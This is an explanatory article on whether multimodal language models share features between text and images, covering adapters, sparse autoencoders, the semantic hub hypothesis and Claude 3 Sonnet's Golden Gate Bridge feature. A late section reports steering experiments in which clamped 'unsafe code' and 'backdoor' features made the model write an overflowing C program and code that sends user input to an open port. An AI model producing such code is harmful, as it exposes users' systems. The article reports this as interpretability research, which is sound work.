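# Shared features for text and images in multimodal language models

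## What it means for text and images to share a feature

A multimodal language model handles some other kind of data besides text, very often images. The form in which information reaches or leaves the model, here text or image, is its *modality*. Such a model can answer a question about the Golden Gate Bridge whether the user types the name or uploads a photograph. This raises the question of whether the same thing inside the model responds to both the name and the photograph. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to both, and researchers have since looked for such features in other models. Their answers differ, partly because the models differ and partly because "the same thing" can mean at least five things.

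### How an image enters a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. An image has no tokens to look up, so the model needs another way to turn it into a sequence of vectors. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) does this by cutting the image into square patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels with 14-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 576 vectors. The network flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. A transformer, the standard architecture of language models, then processes these vectors as it would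 the vectors for text tokens.

A network of this sort usually serves as the *vision encoder* in a *vision-language model* (VLM), a language model that also accepts images as input. Many VLMs use the encoder from CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions together so that a matching picture and caption get similar vectors. This matters for any claim that text and images share a feature, because language has already influenced a CLIP encoder's output before the language model receives it.

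The encoder's vectors still have the wrong length and lie in the wrong space. A small trained network, the *adapter*, converts them. In LLaVA, the open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built, the adapter is one matrix:

$$\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{Z}_v$$

Here $\mathbf{Z}_v$ holds the encoder's vectors for the picture, $\mathbf{W}$ is the trained matrix, and $\mathbf{H}_v$ holds the resulting *visual tokens*, each with as many dimensions as a word's embedding. The model then puts visual and text tokens in one sequence and needs no special components after that. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL puts the patch vectors into the context like the embedding of any other token.

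Each layer of the language model then does two things. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and a small network called an MLP works on each position by itself. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{h}' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h}')$$

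where $\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ (the formula leaves out a rescaling step before each operation). This running sum is the *residual stream*. Visual tokens and text tokens pass through the same layers and have the same number of dimensions, so a researcher can compare them at any depth. Of course, the fact that two vectors have the same length doesn't make them mean the same thing.

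### Three ways to build the model

*Adapter-based* models join a vision encoder and a language model that developers trained separately. Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix $\mathbf{W}$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the matrix and the language model together but kept the encoder frozen. The language model is unchanged after the first stage, so any overlap between pictures and words inside it must come from features it had already learned from text.

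Later adapter-based models are more complicated. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer adapter that compresses each 2-by-2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token. The developers trained the adapter alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all parts together on about a trillion more in the next stage. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the residual stream at the first three layers of the language model. Image information therefore also enters after the input, and layer-by-layer comparisons of text and images have to account for this.

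Developers of *early-fusion* models train one network on text and image tokens together from the start, rather than adding images to an existing text model. Meta's Chameleon, for instance, converts each picture into discrete tokens from a fixed list, so the network predicts image and text tokens in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compares early-fusion models with models of similar size that have a separate encoder, a comparison needed to distinguish the effect of design from the effect of scale. Papers don't all use the fusion labels in the same way, though. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) classifies LLaVA as "late fusion" and Qwen3-VL as "mid-fusion", although both attach an encoder to a language model through an adapter.

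*Unified multimodal models* generate images as well as text. This category overlaps with the other two; Chameleon, for example, is also an early-fusion model. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes models that predict image tokens one at a time, models such as Transfusion that process both modalities in one transformer but generate images by diffusion (starting from noise and removing it in steps), and assemblies in which a VLM passes its internal vectors to a separate image generator. If the same weights process text and generate images, the words a model reads and the images it produces could share features. In an assembly, the generator has its own weights, so any features that text and images share in the VLM's layers don't extend into the generator.

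### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A *neuron* is a single unit in the middle of one of the MLPs, and its activation is a number. Many neurons are active in several unrelated contexts, so researchers looking for concepts tend to study *features* instead, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for a recognisable property of the input. This approach is based on two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

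If both are right, an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large stock, and the task is to recover the stock. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that researchers train for this purpose. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\big)$$

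The decoder rebuilds the original vector from those activities:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

And training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\Big]$$

The symbols are as follows.

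- $\mathbf{x}$ is a residual-stream vector of $D$ numbers, rescaled so that its squared length averages $D$, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the attempt to rebuild it.
- $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, much larger than $D$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activity of feature $i$.
- $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is row $i$ of the encoder's weights. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or positively active.
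- $\mathbf{d}_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder's weights. This column is the feature's direction.
- $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ are learned offsets.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over the training data, $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the length of a vector, and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity.

The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises having many features active at once, which produces sparsity. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, training could make the second term almost zero by shrinking every activity and lengthening every column to match.

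Templeton and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to learn dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The dictionaries seem to capture something that individual neurons don't, since for 82% of a sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. But an SAE is a separate tool that describes the model's activations imperfectly, and these dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The model may therefore have a feature common to words and pictures even if a dictionary has no entry for it.

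Four more terms come up repeatedly. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the input mentions a bridge. Researchers add a *steering vector* to the activations during processing to push the output towards a concept; "clamping" a dictionary feature to a high value has much the same purpose. The *logit lens* roughly translates an intermediate activation into words by multiplying it by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores for each word in the vocabulary. A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components that carries out a given task. These components can include particular attention heads (the separate units within an attention step) and MLPs.

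### Five senses of "shared"

| Sense | What has to be true of a concept | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The vectors for the word and the picture lie nearer to each other than to unrelated vectors | Cosine similarity, nearest neighbours, logit lens |
| Co-activation | The same neuron or dictionary feature is active for both | Record activations on captions and matching pictures |
| Common direction | Going from "concept absent" to "concept present" moves the vector the same way in both modalities | Compare the two difference vectors, or train a probe on text and try it on images |
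| Transfer of interventions | A change to the activations that works on text inputs has the expected effect on image inputs, or the reverse | Steer one modality with a vector from the other |
| Common circuit | The same components do the work for both | Disable components and compare the damage |

A word and an image of the same thing can have very different representations and still share a feature, as a toy model with a residual stream of only two numbers shows. The first number is 1 when the bridge is present and 0 when it isn't, and the second is 5 for every text token and −5 for every visual token. The word "bridge" is then (1, 5) and any other word (0, 5), while a patch of the bridge is (1, −5) and any other patch (0, −5). Cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, is −0.92 between the word "bridge" and a patch of the bridge, but 0.98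 between "bridge" and an unrelated word. Yet the presence of the bridge changes the representation by (1, 0) in both modalities, and a unit that responds to the first number is active for both the word and the patch.

Now suppose that one attention head carries the first number forward to the answer, and attends only to tokens whose second number is positive. Adding (1, 0) to a text token makes the model mention the bridge, but adding it to a visual token does nothing. The intervention fails to transfer even though text and images share the direction. If a second head does the same for tokens whose second number is negative, the intervention works in both modalities, but through different heads, so text and images still don't share a circuit.

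The constant offset in the toy model is a simplified version of the *modality gap*, the tendency of image and text representations to occupy separate regions of one vector space. Real gaps are less regular, and they make closeness hard to measure because the result depends on what a researcher compares the visual tokens with. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) labelled visual tokens in 15 VLMs by their nearest neighbours and used GPT-5 to judge whether the labels fitted the picture. GPT-5 judged 32% of the visual tokens interpretable when the neighbours came from the language model's input embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. Comparing the same visual tokens with the activations of words in whole sentences raised the figure to 68%.

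Features can also activate together without sharing a direction. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors from CLIP and three similar models, then looked for pairs of features whose activities correlated across matching pictures and captions. This is a looser test than the one in the table, since the two features come from separate dictionaries. In CLIP, the activities of one pair that responds to baseball have a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of the two directions is only 0.58, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. Pairs with higher correlations tended to have more similar directions, but even those with correlations above 0.8 did not share the same one. The decoder columns only estimate the true directions, so some of the angle may be error. The vectors also come from encoders that summarise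 a whole picture or caption, and a language model's layers may behave differently.

Their mathematical argument also implies that the number of shared features a researcher finds can depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose there are $n$ concepts, each with one direction for images and a different one for text, which makes $2n$ directions. If a single dictionary trained on both modalities has at least $2n$ entries, then for very sparse features the reconstruction error is lowest when every direction gets its own entry. "Baseball" then appears twice, once for pictures and once for words, in what is called a *split dictionary*. With fewer than $2n$ entries, distinct directions are merged into common entries. On this account, two researchers studying the same model could disagree about whether its baseball feature is shared because one used a small dictionary and the other a large one.

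## The semantic hub hypothesis, from human memory to language models

Neuroscientists were asking whether words and pictures lead to the same representation long before multimodal models existed. They studied *semantic memory*, a person's general knowledge of things and words, such as the knowledge that a scallop is an edible sea creature. (Remembering that you ate scallops last night is episodic memory.) The *hub-and-spoke theory* is one account of how the brain stores this knowledge, and the semantic hub hypothesis about language models is named after it. Much of the evidence for the theory comes from people who are losing their semantic memory.

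### What patients with semantic dementia lose

Semantic dementia is a disease that slowly destroys semantic memory. On a drive through the countryside, one patient could still remind his wife where to turn, but then he pointed at some sheep and asked her what they were. In 1975, Elisabeth Warrington described three patients who probably had the disease. According to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, they lost specific knowledge before general knowledge, while their memory for events stayed intact.

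*The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues, 2017) reports that patients have trouble in every modality and with virtually every type of concept except simple numbers. Whatever the task, they do worse on unfamiliar things, on atypical members of a category and on questions that need specific knowledge. If words and pictures had separate stores of knowledge, the disease would have to damage both at the same pace to produce this pattern.

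The patients also seem to have lost the knowledge itself, not just access to it. People with semantic aphasia, which can follow a stroke, may fail to name a picture of a tiger too, but they often succeed when the examiner gives them the sound "t". If the examiner gives them "l" instead, they often say "lion". Neither cue helps someone with semantic dementia.

Alzheimer's disease causes widespread damage, whereas the damage in semantic dementia centres on the *anterior temporal lobes*, the front of the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. Lambon Ralph and others therefore proposed, about ten years before the review, that these regions act as a hub. In their theory, regions for vision, sound, action and language (the spokes) store what a thing looks like, sounds like and so on. The hub connects the spokes and represents which concepts have similar meanings. Earlier researchers had mostly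 overlooked these regions because strokes seldom damage them and brain scans tend to pick up too little of their activity.

A computational argument also supports the hypothesis. Scallops and prawns differ in almost every property the senses can detect, yet people know they are similar kinds of thing. A system that only linked modalities directly, such as the look of a scallop to its name, would struggle to learn this, because no single modality reveals the similarity. Neural networks with an intermediate layer shared by all modalities can learn it.

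The spokes still matter. Briefly disrupting the lateral anterior temporal lobe with magnetic stimulation slows healthy people's responses to questions about all kinds of things, while stimulating a parietal region that codes how to handle objects impairs performance mainly for man-made objects.

### The view without a hub, and the graded hub

Some researchers reject the hub. On the *distributed-only* view, concepts come from direct connections among the regions for perception, action and language. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* describes another alternative, in which the structure of language lets people generalise across concepts without a general-purpose hub. Others accept a hub but place it in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson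 and colleagues (2024) still called the way the brain binds these representations together controversial.

The distributed-only view has difficulty explaining how damage in one area can affect every modality. But a simple hub does not easily explain why some patients lose knowledge of certain categories much more than others. After herpes encephalitis, for instance, patients often do worse with living things than with man-made ones.

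Lambon Ralph and colleagues answer this by proposing a *graded* hub. The lower outer part of the anterior temporal lobe responds to meaning in any modality. Parts nearer the midline respond more to pictures and concrete concepts, and parts along the top respond more to speech and abstract concepts. A simulation by Plaut shows how this could arise. When he gave the hub's units stronger connections to nearby spokes, units close to the visual spoke contributed to every task, but most to visual ones. The anatomy is consistent with this. *A structural connectivity convergence zone in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes* found that the connection patterns of the whole temporal lobe converge on its lower front part. If a hub can be graded, a unit that prefers pictures is no evidence against one, as long as the unit also contributes when the input is a word.

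### Neurons that respond to a face and a name

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy, which lets researchers record single neurons while the patients look at pictures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) found neurons in the medial temporal lobe that respond to very different pictures of the same person, and in some cases to the person's written name. According to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, one of these neurons fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and places.

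Later recordings also tested responses to speech. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. Researchers call such neurons *concept cells*. They are a minority even among highly selective neurons. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 units responded to exactly one picture, and only 86 (27%) also responded to the matching written name.

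So a single human neuron can respond to a concept in both modalities, but this is weak evidence for the hub-and-spoke theory. The 86 cells were in the hippocampus, the amygdala and the parahippocampal cortex, not in the area that Lambon Ralph and colleagues identify as the centre of the hub. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that medial temporal neurons tend to leave out sensory features, which suits their function in memory, and that the neocortex supplies those features. A recording also doesn't show that recognising Aniston depends on the neuron.

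A hub also has to represent which concepts are alike, and a neuron that responds to only one person can't do that by itself. The Aniston neuron, however, was not perfectly selective. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that it also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow but not to a picture of Aniston beside Brad Pitt. Perhaps it encoded the series, or an association between the two actresses, more than Aniston herself.

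### The hypothesis for language models

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that language models have a similar hub. On their account, the early layers map every type of input (English, Chinese, code, images, sound) into one representation space, the middle layers compute in that space, and the last layers turn the result into output. They derived two predictions, here called nearness and readability.

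*Nearness* concerns inputs with the same meaning. Let $M(w)$ be the model's internal vector for an input $w$. Let $w_1$ be, say, a photograph, $w_2$ its caption and $u_2$ the caption of an unrelated photograph. Then at the depth of the hub

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(w_1),\,M(w_2)\big) > \mathrm{sim}\big(M(w_1),\,M(u_2)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity.

*Readability* applies when one type of data, usually English, dominates a model's training. Let $w$ be an input of another type, $t_{\text{dom}}$ the word that continues it in the dominant language, and $t_{\text{in}}$ the continuation in the input's own form. Then

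$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(w),\,\mathrm{emb}(t_{\text{dom}})\big) > \mathrm{sim}\big(M(w),\,\mathrm{emb}(t_{\text{in}})\big)$$

where $\mathrm{emb}$ gives a token's vector in the output vocabulary matrix. Given the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", the vector in a middle layer should lie closer to the English "write" than to the Chinese word for it. With the dot product as the similarity, this amounts to comparing two logit lens probabilities.

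The nearness prediction is easier to satisfy than it looks, because it compares two candidates of the same data type. In the toy model with a two-number residual stream, the word "bridge" has a cosine similarity of −0.92 with a patch of the bridge and −0.98 with any other patch, so the prediction holds even though the word and the patch point in almost opposite directions. Wu and colleagues chose a relative test because absolute similarities are hard to interpret in spaces with many dimensions, but a model can pass it with a very large modality gap.

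### Tests on languages, arithmetic and code

To compare languages, Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix. In each layer, they subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs from that of translation pairs. Translations were more similar, most clearly in the middle layers, and this was also true in BLOOM.

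Readability depended on the model, as predicted. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its vectors were closer to the English continuation than to the Chinese one from about layer 17 until layer 31, near the end. In Baichuan-2, Chinese was prominent in the middle layers even for English input. BLOOM had no clear dominant language in its middle layers.

The arithmetic results are mixed. The vector for "5+3" was closer to the one for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value, so the similarity doesn't come only from matching digits to number words. But when Llama-3 had to complete an expression such as "8=5+", the English word and the numeral had about the same logit lens probability until around layer 25, after which the numeral became more probable, whereas readability requires the English word to be more probable.

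In Python code, Llama-2's middle layers often gave English continuations. After a comma in a list, "and" was more probable than "or" or "not" across 6,923 cases, although Python doesn't allow "and" there. Before a function's argument, the vector was at first closer to the argument's name, such as "end", and became closer to the programmer's expression only in the final layers.

Wu and colleagues' best control for surface overlap was in a test that compared sentences with their logical structures. A sentence such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" shares many words with its logical structure, and this overlap alone could make their vectors similar. The researchers therefore swapped the two names in the logical structure, which changes who sold to whom but keeps the same set of words. In most models, the sentence was still closer to the correct structure than to the swapped one, though BLOOM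 did little better than chance.

### Tests on images and sound

For images, the researchers took 1,000 photographs with captions and compared the image and caption vectors in LLaVA and Chameleon. In both models, matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones. They point out that neither model's training explicitly rewards this similarity, unlike CLIP's. But LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder for images, so the result for Chameleon, an early-fusion model, is more informative.

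They didn't test readability on images, arguing that the vocabulary has no image tokens to compare with English words. This is true of LLaVA but not of Chameleon, where some version of the test might be possible. Instead they showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images and found the word nearest to each visual token. At the best layers, this was the correct colour word a little over 20% of the time. That is far above chance for a whole vocabulary, but nearly 80% of the visual tokens were closest to something else. The logit lens may partly explain this, since Krojer and colleagues found that far more visual tokens were interpretable when compared with words in context.

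For sound, they used SALMONN, a language model with audio input, and 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking". In the intermediate layers, clips were closer to their own labels than to other labels.

All of this could be true of a representation that the model never uses. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the vectors with English words and watched the output:

| Input | Model | Change | Result |
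|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Chinese text | Llama-2, Llama-3 | Add the difference between "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17 | Sentiment shifts about as well as with Spanish or Chinese steering words |
| Sums such as "4=1+3" | Llama-2, Llama-3 | Add "two" minus "three" at the plus sign | Over 90% of 846 sums, at best, change correctly, for example to "4=1+2+1" |
| Python calls to "range(end)" | Llama-2 | Add "start" minus "end" at the bracket | Up to 67% of 159 calls become "range(0, end)" |
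| Images of two colours | Chameleon | Replace the vectors for one colour with a vector for a third | Over 80% of 48 cases, at the best layer, give the new colour and the untouched one |
| Animal sounds | SALMONN | Add another animal's name minus the right one at layer 13 | "Is this animal a mammal?" gets the intended answer more often |

The sums are the most convincing evidence because the model adds "+1" to keep the equation balanced, rather than just repeating the number the researchers put in. SALMONN similarly has to determine whether the new animal is a mammal.

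The image experiment supports a weaker conclusion than its success rate suggests. The second colour is a good control, because a model that just repeated the inserted word would tend to get both colours wrong. But the researchers overwrote the visual tokens, from the chosen layer to the last, with a vector made from English words. Success shows that Chameleon can use such a vector at a picture's position, but not that the vectors it computes from real pictures use the same direction. Adding a small change to the original vectors, as in the audio test, would be better evidence, and later steering studies on images do this.

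### Separately trained models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed a related idea, that networks trained separately, on different data and for different purposes, are converging on a common statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's ideal forms. The reasoning, as summarised in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), is that pictures and texts are partial observations of the same world, so models of the two should become more alike as they improve.

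To test this, researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the matching texts, and ask whether the two models arrange them in the same way. One measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For item $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ items closest to it in the vision model, and $N_Y(i)$ the $k$ closest in the language model. The score over $n$ items is

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

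Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among all the items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can raise such scores. When the vector length $d$ is large compared with the number of items $n$, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated data, because its chance level grows roughly as $d/n$. In the comparisons they re-examined, $d/n$ went as high as 8. The chance level of mKNN is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the model's width, which is about 1% with 10 neighbours and 1,024 items. Depth can also raise scores, because Huh and colleagues reported the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could score high by chance.

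Their remedy is to shuffle the pairs, so that each picture goes with a random text, and compute the score again many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed score and $s_{\max}$ the highest possible one. When the original analysis took the best pair of layers, they take the best pair in every shuffle too.

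Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while mKNN's stayed near 0.85. The models' representations become more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those items are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. The difference between the CKA and mKNN results may not be purely due to global versus local structure, since *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures also differ in what they compare.

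There are conceptual objections too. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that it's unclear what the models are supposed to converge on, because a probability distribution over events in the world isn't itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that measures of this type can't show what a representation is about.

Even perfect convergence between two models wouldn't mean that text and images share features inside one model. Suppose a single model represents every picture as $(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{0})$ and its caption as $(\mathbf{0}, \mathbf{v})$, with the same list of numbers $\mathbf{v}$ in different halves of the vector. Each picture then has the same neighbours among pictures as its caption has among captions, so mKNN is 1. But every picture is at right angles to every caption, so pictures are not near their own captions, and a steering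 vector from text would change nothing in the half that pictures use. Separately trained models can differ in the same way, so researchers need a trained matrix to map one model's vectors to the other's. Wu and colleagues compared vectors within one model directly, without a matrix, which is a stricter test of sharing.

### What would count against a hub, and where the brain comparison fails

Nearness is a weak requirement, but a model must meet it to have a hub in Wu and colleagues' sense. If matching pictures and captions were no closer than mismatched ones at any layer, the model would have no such hub. Similarity that disappeared under a stricter control would also count against a hub. Their mismatched captions came from other photographs, so a model could pass by representing only which objects are present. A harder test, like the one with the swapped names, would compare a photograph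 of a dog chasing a man with the caption "a man chases a dog".

A direction that changes answers about text but never about pictures, at any layer or strength, could refute the claim that models use the hub. So could a set of components whose removal wipes out a concept in text but not in pictures, if removing a different set does the reverse. Wu and colleagues added and replaced vectors but didn't disable anything, so their experiments have no equivalent of the patients' losses. An experiment that disabled components would need care, because disabling the layers that produce the answer would hurt both modalities even if they shared no knowledge. Similarity between text and pictures in the last layers is also weak evidence of a hub, because a model that describes pictures in words has to represent words by then, with or without a hub.

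The comparison with the brain also has limits. Disease can destroy the brain region that serves as the hub while much of the rest survives, but the proposed hub in a language model is a space of vectors in the middle layers, which process every token. The hub in Llama-3 is anchored in English, whereas the centre of the brain's hub is not tied to any modality. This makes the model closer to the rival theory that language organises concepts. Patients with semantic dementia can keep simple number knowledge, yet arithmetic provides some of the best evidence for a hub in models. People also build concepts from words and perception throughout their lives, while the language model in LLaVA had learned its concepts from text before it was given any images.

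## Dictionary features in Claude that respond to words and photographs

Wu and colleagues compared whole vectors, so they could show that a photograph lies closer to its own caption than to the caption of another photograph, but not what the two vectors have in common. A dictionary feature can help identify what they share. If one feature of an SAE is active for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" and for a photograph of the bridge, but not for unrelated words and photographs, researchers can name what the words and the photograph have in common. The best-known examples come from Templeton and colleagues, who reported in May 2024 that many of their features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to both text and images.

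### Why training on text alone makes pictures a test

Templeton and colleagues trained all three of their dictionaries only on activations from text, although Sonnet also accepts images. When they later gave Sonnet images, they used the encoder weights that the SAE had learned from text to compute which features were active.

Because the dictionary was trained only on text, the pictures test whether its features generalise. If Sonnet represented pictures along directions unrelated to the ones it uses for words, the encoder would still produce numbers for a photograph of the bridge, but the active features would be arbitrary, and the bridge feature would be no more likely to be among them than the feature for Belgium. A dictionary trained on both text and images would provide a weaker test because, as Lee and colleagues' argument implies, a small one can merge separate directions for words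 and pictures into a single entry. A text-only dictionary has no picture directions to merge, so if its features match the right pictures, the match comes from the model.

Even so, a match shows only that the same feature activates on both text and images. A feature activates whenever the dot product of its encoder row with the activation exceeds a threshold, which can happen for both even if the text and image directions differ. In the baseball example from CLIP, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58. A vector of length 10 along the image direction therefore has a component of 5.8 along the text direction, which could well be enough to activate a feature learned from text.

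### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The bridge feature belongs to the largest dictionary, which has 34 million features. Of these, 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million live ones. On text, the bridge feature's strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge. To test other languages, the researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In all six languages, the bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other feature.

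The most informative result for photographs is a ranking of the features active on one picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some features were strongly active on many images regardless of content, so the researchers excluded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. They separately ranked the features active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", without this filter.

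| Rank | Features active on the word | Features active on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Golden Gate Bridge | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | The word "bridge" in several languages | Places and phone numbers in San Francisco |
| 3 | Words in phrases with "Golden Gate" | Places and phone numbers in San Francisco (another feature) |
| 4 | The word "Bridge" in names of particular bridges | Landmarks and nature trails |
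| 5 | Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu | Not reported |

The same feature ranks first on both lists, out of millions, which would be very unlikely if Sonnet's representations of words and pictures had nothing in common. But it is the only feature on both lists. Several of the other features for the word concern wording, while the others for the picture concern the place. The lists are too short to show how much they would overlap further down.

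Templeton and colleagues don't explain why some features are active on almost any picture, but the modality gap could be the cause. In the toy model with a two-number residual stream, the second number is −5 for every visual token, so any feature whose encoder row has a negative weight on that number gets the same boost from every picture.

To find out whether the bridge feature affects what Sonnet does, the researchers clamped it. They split the activation at each token into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set the feature's activity in the reconstruction to a chosen value $c$, and kept the error as it was. The net effect is to move the vector along the feature's direction:

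$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

When $c$ was set to ten times the feature's highest activity on the training text, Sonnet identified itself as the bridge. In its summary of the research, Anthropic quotes Sonnet's answer to a question about its physical form: "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…". For a limited time, Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model with this feature amplified. Willison (2024) called it absurdly fun and weird.

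The researchers usually needed values far outside the normal range, such as ten times the maximum, to get interesting results, perhaps because related features are normally active together and they changed only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, Sonnet typically produced nonsense. The steering experiments also provide little evidence about images, because the published ones all used text prompts. A matching experiment would set the bridge feature to zero while Sonnet processes a photograph of the bridge and check whether Sonnet can still name the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report no such experiment, so although they show that features activate for both text and images, their evidence that features influence behaviour is limited to text.

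### Security flaws in code and in photographs

Security flaws are a harder case than the bridge because they have no typical appearance. The *unsafe code* feature, from the 1-million-feature dictionary, is active on code with vulnerabilities and on images of people bypassing security measures. The researchers found it by fitting a linear classifier to feature activities on a small set of secure and vulnerable code. When they clamped the feature to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a C program that reserves one byte too few for a piece of text, so copying the text overflows the space. The program also never frees the memory.

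A *backdoor* feature from the largest dictionary is active on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It's also active on images of hidden cameras and audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive inside, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Clamping the feature made Sonnet write a backdoor that opens a network port and sends user input to it.

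If each feature has one meaning in both modalities, that meaning must be broader than the feature's label. "Getting round protection" and "concealed access" would fit the pictures better than anything about code. Alternatively, a feature may be responding to words in some of the pictures. An advertisement for a keylogger probably has the product's name or purpose printed on it, and Sonnet can read text in images. Retesting the same pictures with the writing blurred would separate the two explanations, but Templeton and colleagues report no such control.

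The paper also examines a third code feature, for errors. It's active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The paper describes no image examples for this feature, and it's unclear whether the researchers found none or didn't look. This is a general problem with the evidence.

### How common are such features?

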